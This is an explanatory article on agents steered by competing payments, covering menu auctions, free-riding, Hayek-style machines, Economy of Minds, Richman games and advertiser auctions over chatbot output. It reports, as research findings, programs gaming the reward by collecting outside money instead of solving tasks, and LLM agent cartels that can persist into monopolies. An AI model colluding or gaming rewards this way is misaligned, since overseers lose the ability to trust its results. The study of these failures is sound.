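# Agents whose every step is chosen by live payments from competing payers

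## How payments can choose an agent's next action

An agent is a person or program that acts for others, as a lawyer acts for a client or a software agent acts for whoever set it up. People usually picture an agent with one employer, or several who agree. Some agents instead receive payments from many parties who want incompatible things, and the payments determine what the agent does next.

For example, a coding agent might maintain a free mapping program and have computing time for one more job today. Action A is to add a route-planning feature that a delivery company wants. Action B is to fix a bug that crashes the program on older phones, which matters to four cycling clubs. The volunteer who runs the project has told the agent to do whichever job has more total money offered for it at six o'clock, and offers arrive through the afternoon.

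The volunteer is a *principal*, a party the agent acts for and whose wishes should count in its choice. The company and the clubs are *payers*, a term for anyone whose money affects the agent's next action, whether or not they have authority over it. Each of their offers is a *bid*, which is money tied to an action or to the right to choose one. *Bystanders* are those who are affected by the choice but have paid nothing, such as people with old phones who have never heard of the six o'clock deadline, or a cycling club that chooses not to pay.

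In ordinary professional life, paying for someone's work doesn't necessarily give the payer authority over it. Under the American Bar Association's *Law Firms And Associations*, a comment on its rules for lawyers, a lawyer's obligation to the client stays the same when someone else pays the fee. The North Carolina State Bar's *Establishing Boundaries* cites the matching prohibition, that a lawyer may not let the person who pays "direct or regulate" the lawyer's professional judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, draws a similar line. It ranks instructions by the sender's role, with OpenAI above the developer of a product and the developer above the user, and the size of a payment doesn't affect the ranking. Instructions inside a web page or a tool's output have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. The mapping agent fits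 this scheme because the volunteer delegated authority through the six o'clock instruction. If the volunteer withdrew that instruction, the company's payments would give it no authority over the agent.

### What the money does

Money can enter such a decision at four different points.

In an auction, the winning payment buys control of one of the agent's steps. The volunteer sells the agent's next hour, and the winner decides what the agent does during it.

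A fee for each message or call pays for the agent to read the message or run the call. A company that pays 50 cents doesn't get it back, whatever the result.

A bounty is a payment for a finished result. The clubs offer $8 for a working repair and pay nobody until they receive one, so the agent bears the risk of wasted work.

In a market, payments move a price. A *prediction market share* is a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% probability. At that price, anyone who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents per share, and their buying pushes the price up. Prices can then influence the agent's next action in two ways. In a *decision market*, traders price some outcome under each option, such as the number of users next June if the agent does A and if it does B, and the volunteer tells the agent to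 take the option with the better price. Futarchy is government by this rule. The market can also reward the agent for acting without instructions. If shares in "the old-phone fault is gone by Friday" cost 30 cents, an agent able to repair the fault can buy 100 of them for $30, do the repair and collect $100.

Many of these systems use smart contracts and stablecoins. A smart contract is a program that releases money automatically when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its price at one dollar. Programs can use stablecoins to pay each other small sums without a bank account.

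### Three rules for paying

Suppose one company could buy the agent's hour outright. The delivery company values it at $10 and a rival values it at $7.

In a *first-price auction* the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The delivery company won't bid $10, because winning at that price leaves it with no gain. It will lower its bid towards what it guesses the rival will offer, and if that guess is too low, the hour can go to the rival, which values it less.

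In a *second-price auction*, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, here $7. The company's bid now affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Compared with bidding its true value of $10, bidding $12 could only add wins at prices above $10, which lose money, and bidding $8 could only forfeit wins at prices between $8 and $10, which would have made money. So bidding the true value is the best strategy. This result holds only if each bidder's value doesn't depend on what the others know. When it does, the economists Chung and Ely show that the generalised version of the rule has many equilibria, many of them inefficient.

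In an *all-pay contest*, every competitor bears its own cost, but only the winner gets the prize. Bounties often work this way for the agents who pursue them. If two coding agents each spend $6 on computing to compete for the clubs' $8 bounty, they spend $12 between them to win $8.

### One agent, several paymasters

The four clubs want the same repair, and all four get it if it happens, so an auction of the whole hour doesn't quite describe the mapping agent's afternoon. Economists model this as *common agency*, in which several principals each offer one agent payments that depend on what it does. A principal here is any payer, with or without authority. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extended the standard theory of one employer and one agent to several principals who try to influence the same agent independently and at the same time. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and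 Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presented the bidding version, meant to cover contractors bidding for parts of a government project, diners tipping a waiter, and lobbyists courting an official.

Each payer gives the agent a menu that lists the possible actions and the sum it offers for each. The agent adds up the offers for each action, subtracts its own cost of doing it, and takes the action with the largest remainder. Each payer then pays what it offered for that action, as in a first-price auction. If payer *i* values action *s* at gᵢ(s) and offers fᵢ(s), and the action costs the agent d(s), the agent picks the *s* that maximises Σfᵢ(s) − d(s), and payer *i* ends up with gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s). *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) starts from the known result that menus can reproduce any equilibrium outcome the payers could reach with more elaborate schemes.

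Suppose the delivery company values A at $10 and each of the four clubs values B at $2. Neither side cares about the other's job, and the agent's costs are the same for both. Together, the clubs can offer at most $8 for B without paying more than the repair is worth to them, so the company only needs to offer slightly more than $8. If it offers $8.01, the agent does A. The company comes out $1.99 ahead, the volunteer's project collects $8.01, and the clubs pay nothing and get nothing.

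What the company pays for A depends entirely on how much the clubs want B. If the company valued A at $100, it would still pay $8.01, and if the clubs lost interest in B, it would pay a cent. If the clubs instead valued B more, at $2.40 each, B would still lose, by $9.60 to $10, and the only effect would be to raise the company's payment to $9.61. Bernheim and Whinston conclude more generally that the decision-maker's income rises with the level of conflict between the payers. Whoever collects the agent's earnings therefore has some reason to favor such conflict.

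Whether an action wins depends as much on how cheaply its backers can pay as on how strongly they want it. Suppose the clubs have spare computing power that costs them $1 to supply and is worth $1.30 to the agent. If B is worth $8 to them, they can now make offers worth up to $10.40 to the agent, which is enough for B to win.

One advantage of adding up dollars is that the company can't gain influence by splitting its $8.01 across a hundred accounts, because the total stays the same. A rule that counted payers would favour the clubs by four to one, but the company could outnumber them with five *Sybil identities*, accounts run by one party that pose as separate payers.

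Bernheim and Whinston prove that in every truthful equilibrium, as they call it, the agent takes the action with the greatest total value to the payers and itself. An equilibrium is a set of offers that no payer can improve on by changing its own offers alone. It is truthful when each payer's offers differ between actions by exactly as much as its values do, except that no offer goes below zero. The result is efficient only in a narrow sense, because the total leaves out anyone who isn't a payer. If a thousand walkers with old phones would each gain 50 cents from the repair but can't make offers, their $500 isn't counted.

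Some equilibria aren't truthful. In an example from Bernheim and Whinston, two bidders compete for an object that divides into two pieces. The best division gives each bidder the piece it prefers, for a total value of 12. But if both bid only for the whole object, neither gains by bidding for a single piece, and the object goes undivided to a bidder who values it at 8. The seller collects 7, compared with 3 in the truthful equilibrium.

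Laboratory evidence suggests that people do tend to back only one action. In *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999) propose a simpler equilibrium, in which each payer offers money for at most one action, and test it in a game where it and the truthful equilibrium predict different choices. The agent took the action predicted by the simpler equilibrium in 65% of matches and the one predicted by the truthful equilibrium in less than 5%. The efficiency result still holds for the choice between A and B, because each payer wants only one of them and the truthful offers already have the simpler form. It looks much less reliable when there is also an action C that everyone could accept, because payers who back only their favourites offer nothing for the compromise.

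### Why a crowd bids less than it is worth

The $8 behind B was the most the four clubs would pay between them. Each club benefits fully from the repair no matter who pays for it, so each would like the other three to pay. This is *free-riding*, an old worry about anything people enjoy in common. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 remark that each person has a selfish interest in pretending to care less about a collective good than they do. If every club offers only $1 in the hope of getting B for less, the company wins with $4.01.

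In that case free-riding only makes the company's victory cheaper, but in others it can reverse the result. If the repair is worth $3 to each of the four clubs, or $12 in all, B ought to win. The clubs need to offer just over $10 in total, or about $2.51 each. If three of them offer that and the fourth offers $1, the total for B is only $8.53, and the company can outbid them.

Bernheim and Whinston argue that this doesn't have to happen. A club pays its offer only if B wins, and when everyone knows everyone's values, the clubs' offers can settle at the exact sum they need. A club that then offers a cent less loses a repair worth $3 that it was getting for about $2.51, so no club lowers its offer. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on everyone knowing everyone's values.

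Martimort and Stole (2015), in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information*, relax part of that assumption by letting only the agent know what the work costs it. Each payer then offers a little less, to avoid overpaying an agent that would have done the job for less. Each payer holds back separately, so the reductions add up. If *n* equal payers share a total value *S* for each unit of work, their combined offer per unit is *n* × max(*S*/*n* − *h*, 0), where *h* is the amount each holds back. For the same total value of $8, with *h* at 50 cents, a single payer would offer $7.50, four payers with $2 each would offer a total of $6, and sixteen payers with 50 cents each would offer nothing.

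The US Federal Communications Commission, which auctions radio licences, has met the same difficulty in practice. It calls this the threshold problem, in which several small bidders struggle to top one bid on a large package. Strack (2009), in *Choosing Between Package and Non-Package Bidding in FCC Auctions*, expects the problem to grow with the number of small bidders who must coordinate, which agrees with Martimort and Stole. He also expects it to be worse when the small bidders differ from one another, whereas Martimort and Stole find that a group with one large stakeholder and several small ones has more influence than a group of equals. They may both be right, since Strack is considering the difficulty of agreeing who pays what, while in Martimort and Stole's model the large stakeholder keeps paying after the small ones have dropped out.

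Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey (2008), in *A Market-based Approach to Establishing Licensing Rules*, tested a group like this in a laboratory. Two bidders wanted blocks of radio spectrum for their exclusive use. Five or six others wanted blocks left open to everyone, and the auctioneer added their bids together. Each participant knew only their own values. In one auction, the six bidders for open spectrum valued a first open block at 440 in total but bid 260. Two of them valued it at 60 each and got the same open spectrum, but one bid 20 and paid 15.38, while the other bid 10 and paid 7.69.

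The 260 won that block. The six bid 200 for a second block, which was worth 280 to them, and lost to a rival's bid of 240. The group should have won two blocks in each of the 34 auctions, but it won both in four, one in 28 and none in two. Free-riding explains part of this. Holding back could also benefit the group as a whole, because all blocks sold at a single price and a serious bid for the second would have raised the price of the first. The auctions still achieved 95% of the possible value on average.

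The mapping agent's case is simpler than most. It sees every offer before it acts, the payers are who they appear to be, and it does the job that the payments selected. Working systems relax each of these conditions in some way, and two questions apply to all of them: whose demands prevail, and what goes wrong.

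## Auctions for the right to act inside one machine

In some systems, the bidders are parts of a single machine, unlike the mapping agent's payers, who were outside it and had their own money. These parts bid in a currency that exists only inside the machine, and the highest bidder decides what the machine does next. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, mostly to learn which steps deserve credit when a long series of them ends in success.

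### The Hayek machine

John Holland's classifier system was probably the first such auction, according to Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. It consists of simple rules that each post a message when some condition holds. Rules whose conditions hold bid against each other, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that were active one step earlier. This is called a *bucket-brigade payment*, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. A rule that never receives a reward directly can still earn money by setting up the rule that does. But Holland's system could create money from nothing, and the rules active at the moment of success usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit by being active at that moment even if it made things worse.

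The computer scientist Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to close such loopholes. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes the first version, in which the price of using a program comes to estimate the reward that will follow, and the program with the highest estimate acts next. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that the machine solved harder block-stacking problems than any earlier learning algorithm.

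*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in detail. The machine holds hundreds or thousands of small programs, each with some money. In every auction, each program works out what it would do and estimates what the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction for the right to act, then acts and collects any reward as well as the next winner's bid.

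One of the machine's tasks was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player frees a marked car from a traffic jam. Four programs solved puzzle 20 over five auctions. The winning bids were 6.75, 7.37, 9.21, 13.74 and 13.85, and the final reward was 13. The first program paid 6.75 to the house and received 7.37 from the second, a gain of 0.62. The second program gained 1.84 and the third 4.53. These three profited without freeing the car because each left the puzzle in a state that another program would pay more for. The fourth program won the last two auctions, so it paid its final bid to itself. It lost 0.74 on this puzzle, having paid the third program 13.74 for a reward of 13, but it was making money on other puzzles.

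A program with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting sum and takes about a tenth of the copy's later profits. Every program also pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses, and the machine deletes programs whose wealth falls below their starting sum.

The main test was Blocks World, in which the machine must copy the colours of one stack of blocks onto another and gets a reward only when the whole copy is right. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved stacks of at most eight. The programs in that run had a built-in instruction that counted correct blocks. Without it, the machine managed stacks of about 50.

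### Why the money had to balance

Baum and Durdanovic rely on three conditions: everything has a program as its owner, all sales are voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. If the existing programs also accept only profitable deals, a new program can make money only by increasing the total reward that the machine earns from the world.

They tested this by breaking the conditions. When they set the tax too high, money drained out and the economy collapsed into nearly random behaviour. When money came from sources other than rewards, such as new programs arriving with outside funds, the programs learned to collect that money and stopped cooperating on the task. This could happen if newcomers kept arriving with 10 units each and bidding all of it, because whoever acted just before a newcomer would collect 10 units, whether or not it did anything useful. They also weakened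 property rights by drawing the winner in a lottery weighted by bids, instead of taking the highest bid, and the machine then never solved problems of more than six blocks.

This is fairly strong evidence about their own machine, but Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing a later version. Theirs typically stalled at stacks of five blocks. When they added a known set of five good rules by hand, it reached stacks of 30, but it progressed much more slowly once they let new programs join. They suspect that the new programs disrupted the good rules, because a new program always won its auctions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a more recent variant that uses second-price auctions. The variant's designers proved that an equilibrium of the market produces the best overall behaviour.

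### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine using language models. All the agents in a group run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has two prompts. The model uses the first, called the trigger, to decide whether the agent should bid in the current situation. The second contains instructions for what to do if the agent wins. Among the agents whose triggers fire, the one with the highest bid acts.

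Payments follow a bucket-brigade scheme, in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first winner in a task. If a winner with wealth *W* bids *b* and collects a reward *r*, its wealth becomes *W* − *b* + *r*. Agents also pay rent at intervals, so an agent that never wins slowly loses its wealth. An agent whose wealth falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the group. Its replacement gets either a variation on a rich agent's prompts or a corrected version of a failed agent's prompts.

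An agent's bid never changes once set. A newcomer bids slightly more than the highest of the rivals it first meets, so it is certain to win once. Suppose the best rival bids 5 and the newcomer enters at 5.1. If winning brings in 6 on average, the newcomer makes 0.9 each time and takes over that step until another newcomer enters at 5.2. If winning brings in only 4, it loses 1.1 each time and eventually goes bankrupt. Bids therefore climb towards what the step is worth. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid will be no more than one entry premium below that value if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving. They also tried bids written by the language model, a single bid for everyone and bids proportional to wealth, but these fixed bids worked best.

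They tested the system on five tasks. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. The finance task consists of questions about company filings, and the science task consists of open-ended research questions. In chip design, the agents arrange neural-network computations on a processor to reduce the product of energy use and running time. In Cloudcast, they improve a program that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. In the table, a "complete agent" is a single agent on the same model that can attempt the whole task alone. GEA and OpenEvolve are existing systems for self-improving agents.

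| Task | Average | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 (complete agent) |
| Finance, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 (complete agent) |
| Science, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 average, 5.0 best (GEA) |
| Chip design, lower is better | 39.3 over 24 computations | not given | 43.1 (complete agent) |
| Cloudcast cost, lower is better | 673 | 657 | 930 (OpenEvolve) |

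On MATH, the economy's score rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but its mean score is eight points below that of a single complete agent working alone. The market's agents were at a disadvantage because each could write only a few sentences at a time, and the mean is still nearly three times their starting score. On the finance test, the economy's average beats the complete agent's, but only by a question and a half out of 20. The Cloudcast result looks more solid, because even the economy's average cost is well below OpenEvolve's, after 30 rounds of work compared with OpenEvolve's 300.

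It's also unclear how much of this is due to extra computing. The groups had 10 to 17 agents, and the team still plans to compare them with single models on equal computing budgets (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Kempner Institute, Harvard).

Qi and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. On the finance task, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. So most of the benefit seems to come from replacing agents and relatively little from auctioning each turn, although the auction payments help determine which agents go bankrupt. On MATH, changes to the money supply had fairly little effect. Multiplying the rent by ten, cutting rewards to a fifth or quadrupling them lowered the average by between two and five points.

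When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to every tool to the finance group, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while specialists with one tool each kept spreading. Cartels are a more serious worry than such generalists. A single agent that always overbids will go bankrupt, but payments between members of a cartel cancel out. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy is certain to remove a cartel only if every group of members that might survive loses money in dealings with the rest of the system. Otherwise the cartel can persist and may become a monopoly.

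### Richman games

The bidders in these two systems are all paid from the same reward, but the bidders in a Richman game have opposing goals. David Richman suggested these games in the late 1980s, and *Richman Games* (Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues, 1996) works out the theory.

Two players, Blue and Red, share a token that sits on a network of points. Blue wants to get it to point *b*, and Red wants to get it to point *r*. On each turn, each player secretly bids no more than the money they hold. The higher bidder pays their bid to the other player and moves the token one step. A coin toss settles ties. The money is worthless once the game ends.

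Every point *v* has a critical share R(*v*) of the total money. If Blue has more than this share, Blue can force a win, and if Blue has less, Red can. At the two ends, R(*b*) = 0 and R(*r*) = 1. Everywhere else,

R(*v*) = (R⁺(*v*) + R⁻(*v*)) / 2,

where R⁺(*v*) and R⁻(*v*) are the highest and lowest critical shares among the points one step away. Blue's best bid is half the difference between them, as a share of all the money. If Blue started with exactly the critical share and wins the bid, it has just enough left for the better point. If Red outbids it, Red's payment gives Blue at least enough for the worse one.

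On a path of four points, *b* – *x* – *y* – *r*, the formula gives R(*x*) = (0 + R(*y*))/2 and R(*y*) = (R(*x*) + 1)/2. Substituting the first into the second gives R(*y*) = R(*y*)/4 + 1/2, so R(*y*) = 2/3 and R(*x*) = 1/3. Blue needs more than a third of the money when the token is next to *b*, and more than two thirds when it is next to *r*.

Suppose there is $30 in the game, the token is at *y*, and Blue has $21. Blue bids $10, which Red can't match with $9, and moves the token to *x*. Blue now has $11 and Red has $19. Blue bids $10 again. Red can pay $11 to move the token back to *y*, but Blue then has $22, a dollar more than it started with there, so Red can't keep doing this. If Blue had started at *y* with $19, just under two thirds of the money, Red would have had the winning strategy.

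Lazarus and colleagues also show that R(*v*) is Red's chance of winning if a fair coin decides who moves and both play well. From *x*, Red would win one game in three. Blue doesn't need to know how much money Red has. On this path, Blue can bid half its money at *y* and all of it at *x*, and Blue wins with probability 1 if it began with more than the critical share.

Under Richman's rule, the loser of each turn receives the winner's payment, so losing now makes it easier to win later. *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (2019) compares this rule with "poorman" bidding, where the winner pays a bank, and "taxman" bidding, which mixes the two. All three have thresholds in games about reaching a target, so thresholds in these games don't require paying the loser.

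With a third player, knowing one player's share is no longer enough to tell who will win. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) gives an example with 11 coins. Player 1 has 3 coins and needs to win at least one of two auctions. Two allies hold the other 8 coins and want to prevent that. The winner of an auction pays its bid in equal parts to the other two players. If the allies have 4 coins each, one of them bids 4, wins, and pays 2 coins to Player 1 and 2 to its partner. Player 1 now has 5 coins, but the partner has 6 and wins the second auction. If one ally instead starts with all 8 coins and wins the first auction with a bid of 4, Player 1 has 5 coins, that ally has 4 and its partner has 2, so Player 1 wins the second auction by bidding 5.

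The allies have 6 coins between them before the second auction in both cases, but the auction doesn't add their bids together. In Avni and Murra's game, a single party that secretly ran both allies as Sybil identities would therefore win with its coins divided equally and lose with all of them in one account. By contrast, the delivery company gained nothing by splitting its money across accounts, because the mapping agent added up the dollars.

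### A robot that feeds cats

Avni and Murra suggest using such games to schedule a machine with several goals. A designer builds a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each goal, and the policies bid from fixed budgets. Shabadi and Mallik (2026) use a similar auction without budgets in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*.

The main example is a robot in a cat shelter. Hungry cats appear at unpredictable places and wander off if the robot takes too long. The robot has a separate policy for each cat, whose only goal is to get that cat fed. Every few steps, the policies bid, and the highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction. When a new cat appears, the designer adds another copy of the policy.

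A policy's *control gain* is how much better its expected result is if it steers until the next auction than if its least helpful rival does. When all the cats are in one corner, every policy's control gain is small because the robot will head there whichever policy wins. When one cat is about to leave and the others are across the room, the policy for that cat has a large control gain.

To stop the policies from always bidding the maximum, Shabadi and Mallik subtract a penalty from a policy's reward in proportion to its bid. The penalty applies only to the winning policy in the winner-pays version and to every bidder in the all-pay version. Nobody receives the penalties, which exist only in the reward that each policy learns to increase during training.

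Their first theorem covers the winner-pays version with whole-number bids. If the largest control gain exceeds the second-largest by more than the penalty per point bid, and the maximum bid is high enough, then the policy with the largest gain wins in every equilibrium where policies don't randomise. Suppose the two largest gains are 10 and 8, and the penalty is 0.5 per point. The weaker policy gains nothing from winning with a bid of 16 or more. The stronger one can bid 16, take a penalty of 8, and still have a net gain of 2.

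The second theorem covers the all-pay version with at least three policies, where the two largest gains, G₁ and G₂, differ from each other and from the rest. Here the policies have to randomise, because any predictable bid would let a rival either beat it narrowly or save its money. The policy with the largest gain wins with probability

1 − G₂ / (2G₁).

For gains of 10 and 8, the stronger policy's chance of winning is 1 − 8/20, or 60%. It picks its bid at random so that the penalty falls anywhere between 0 and 8. The weaker policy bids nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise does the same, while the others bid nothing. The stronger policy wins the 20% of auctions in which the weaker one bids nothing, and half of the remaining 80%. On average, the stronger policy spends 4 on penalties and the weaker one spends 3.2, which equals the weaker one's average gain from winning 40% of the time.

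In theory, all-pay bidding looks worse, because the less urgent policy steers in 40% of these auctions. But it did better in the cat-feeding experiment. On a 30-by-30 grid with eight cats, the all-pay version scored 72.5 and the winner-pays version 49.4, where the score is requests met minus requests that expired. The winner-pays auction did no better than a single policy trained on all the cats at once with rewards weighted by urgency, which scored 51.8, although that policy's results varied much more between runs. The theorems describe policies that have reached equilibrium, and the trained policies only approximate one, which may be why all-pay did so much better than the theory suggests.

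Shabadi and Mallik also tried two Atari games in which the player shoots at enemy ships, and gave each ship its own policy. In Assault, the auctions scored 577 (all-pay) and 556 (winner-pays), against 359 for a single policy. But most bids were zero, which left the choice close to random, so the improvement probably came from dividing up the task rather than from the bidding. In Air-Raid, the auctions scored about 3,900, against 3,549 for the single policy, and this gap was much smaller than the variation between the single policy's runs.

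Without the penalty, all the policies in the cat feeder overbid and the score fell. When the penalty was too high, they stopped bidding. In a harder version, the robot also had to keep its battery charged, and Shabadi and Mallik boosted the charging policy's bids according to the state of the battery. This robot ran out of charge 0.07 times on average, compared with 3.81 for a single policy. The boost contributed to that result along with the auction, since the designers had decided in advance that charging should have priority.

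Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that one urgent cat can beat a majority, and they propose to look at voting as a remedy. Suppose one cat's policy has a gain of 10, and five cats in the opposite corner have policies with gains of 4 each. In the winner-pays version, the robot goes to the single cat because the auction compares bids individually. The mapping agent's rule, which adds up the offers for each action, could send the robot to the five cats instead.

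### Earned budgets and outside budgets

Programs in a Hayek machine mostly get richer by helping to solve the problem, so their wealth reflects past usefulness, and that is a good reason to let a rich program outbid a poor one. The delivery company earned its wealth by delivering parcels, which says very little about whether route planning is the best use of the next hour of work on a free map. If the feature turns out to be useless, the company can still pay for more work on it next week out of its parcel income, and nothing that happens inside the mapping project will bankrupt it. A cartel of human payers can also keep losing money in the auction for as long as its members earn enough elsewhere.

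The closest evidence, from Baum and Durdanovic's experiments with outside money, is discouraging. Collecting newcomers' money was easier for their programs than stacking blocks. Similarly, if bids fund the mapping project, work that attracts payers earns as much as work that improves the map. But the newcomers in the machine had no other use for their funds, whereas a person who bids $8 gives up something else that $8 could buy. A human bid is therefore evidence of how much the payer wants the action, though not of how much good the action will do.

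A limited amount of outside money may also be tolerable. Economy of Minds gives every new agent some starting wealth, and its published rules, unlike the Hayek machine's, don't charge the parent for it. The system still improves with training, perhaps because its agents can't raise their bids to compete for the extra money and because rent removes some of it.

Richman's thresholds depend even more on closed budgets, because they are shares of a fixed total. In the $30 game, Blue reached *x* with $11, just over a third of the money. If Red could then withdraw another $30 from a bank, Blue would hold $11 out of $60, and Red would have the winning strategy. The mapping agent's auction also doesn't compensate losing bidders, because the project keeps the money. Under Richman's rule, the cycling clubs would receive the delivery company's $8.01 and could bid about $16 tomorrow.

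The bid penalty carries over better to human payers. Shabadi and Mallik's policies exaggerated their bids when there was no penalty, and people would presumably exaggerate their urgency too if they could do so for free. With the penalty, each point bid reduces every policy's reward by the same amount, so a higher bid is a fair sign of a larger gain. Bids are a less reliable sign among human payers, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

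The robot's designers also decided who could bid. Cats have no money, but each has a policy that can bid up to the same maximum. If owners had to fund the bids, no one would bid for a stray, and the robot would feed it only if it happened to be on the way to a cat with an owner.

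## Advertisers bidding on a chatbot's words

The mapping agent and the cat-feeding robot do one thing at a time, so a bidder has to wait while the agent does something else. A chatbot's reply can serve several bidders at once because it consists of hundreds of small choices. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text so far, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

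### Mixing the next word

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed letting advertisers bid on those probabilities. Their example is an airline and a resort that both want to advertise trips to Hawaii. If the highest bidder wrote the whole ad, the other would be left out, although a single sentence can easily promote both a flight and a hotel.

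In their *token auction*, each advertiser supplies one bid and a language model that writes the kind of ad it wants. In practice this can be a single model with a different prompt for each advertiser. For each possible next token *t*, the mechanism averages the advertisers' probabilities pᵢ(*t*), weighted by their bids bᵢ:

q(*t*) = Σ bᵢpᵢ(*t*) / Σ bᵢ

Suppose Alpha Airlines bids 2, Beta Resort bids 1, the text so far is "Discover Hawaii with", and the next token can only be "Alpha" or "Beta". The airline's model gives "Alpha" a probability of 0.9 and "Beta" 0.1, while the resort's model gives "Alpha" 0.3 and "Beta" 0.7. The mixed probability of "Alpha" is (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.7, and that of "Beta" is 0.3. The mechanism picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process using both models' probabilities for the next token.

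The payment rule adapts the second-price auction. Without the airline's bid, the resort's model alone would have given "Beta" a 70% chance. The airline's bid of 2 cuts that to 30%. The mechanism draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "Beta" if the number is below Beta's probability and "Alpha" otherwise. The airline pays nothing if its bid doesn't change the result, as with a draw of 0.2, which gives "Beta" either way, or 0.8, which gives "Alpha" either way. A draw of 0.5 gives "Alpha" only because the airline bid, so it pays the smallest bid that would have produced "Alpha". That bid is 0.5, which lowers Beta's probability to exactly 50%. Averaged over all possible draws, the airline pays about 0.26 for this token.

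Bidding only makes sense if a higher bid never gets an advertiser a worse mix of token probabilities. For Dütting and colleagues, one mix is better than another for an advertiser if every token's probability is at least as close to the one the advertiser wants, and on the same side of it. They require two properties. Under *payment monotonicity*, an advertiser pays more for one bid than for another exactly when it gets a better mix. Under *consistent aggregation*, if a bid of 2 gets a better mix than a bid of 1 against some set of rival bids, it can't get a worse mix against any other set. They prove that a mechanism with both properties is equivalent to one in which raising a bid never harms the bidder's mix.

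The weighted average above passes this test, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which is closer to how developers train chatbots on human feedback, fails it. If two advertisers both want a token to have a 50% chance but disagree about the other tokens, equal bids can give that token a 56% chance. An advertiser that raises its bid from near zero then moves the token's chance away from the 50% they both want.

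Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a version of Google's Bard. With the weighted average, the ads named both businesses when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. When the bidders were two competing hotels, the ads named only one, and near the point where the ads switched from one hotel to the other, the model invented a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". It also made up a price of $1,000 for a week at Beta Resort.

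### Bidding on whole replies

Advertisers care about the finished text, but the token auction sells it piece by piece. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, describe an airline that wins every token of a sentence telling people where to book the cheapest flights to Hawaii, then loses the token that would have been its own name. The airline has paid for the sentence and gets nothing from it. In the worked step above, this would happen 30% of the time.

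They also object that an advertiser can gain by submitting a distorted model. Dütting and colleagues assume it can't, but their payment rule seems to allow it. If the airline's model gave "Alpha" a probability of 100% instead of 90%, the airline's bid of 2 would raise the mixed probability to about 77%, at an average cost of 0.30. With an honest model, the airline would have to bid 3.5 to reach the same probability, at an average cost of 0.44.

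Soumalias and colleagues' alternative, MOSAIC, auctions whole replies. The platform's model writes several candidate replies, working from a prompt that describes the advertisers and asks it to try to mention them. Each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to it. The platform then holds a lottery that favours candidates with higher welfare, and the user sees the winner. The welfare of a reply *y* is

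W(*y*) = Σ rᵢ(*y*) + τ log π₀(*y*)

where rᵢ(*y*) is the reply's value to advertiser *i*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the platform's ordinary model, with no advertisers involved, would write it. A reply that the ordinary model would hardly ever write has a large negative logarithm, so it needs a high value to advertisers to make up for that. The platform chooses τ, and a higher τ keeps replies closer to the ordinary ones. Each candidate's chance in the lottery is proportional to exp(W(*y*)/τ), divided by the probability that the prompted model would write it. The division stops the prompt from giving advertisers an extra advantage.

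Suppose there are two candidate replies, one plain and one recommending an online music school, and the prompt makes them equally likely. The school is the only advertiser, it values the recommendation at 2, and τ is 1. The odds are then e² to 1 in favor of the recommendation, so it is chosen 88% of the time, compared with half the time if the school were not advertising.

The platform sets the payment so that advertiser *i*'s expected gain is τ log Σ π₋ᵢ(*y*) exp(rᵢ(*y*)/τ), where π₋ᵢ(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* without that advertiser. The school pays 0.33 on average and gains 1.43. If it claimed a value of 4, the recommendation would win 98% of the time, but the school's payment would rise to 0.60 and its gain would fall to 1.36. Soumalias and colleagues prove that honest reporting is every advertiser's best strategy whatever the others do, with any number of candidates. The standard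 generalisation of the second-price auction would not guarantee this, because it requires the platform to find the best of all possible replies.

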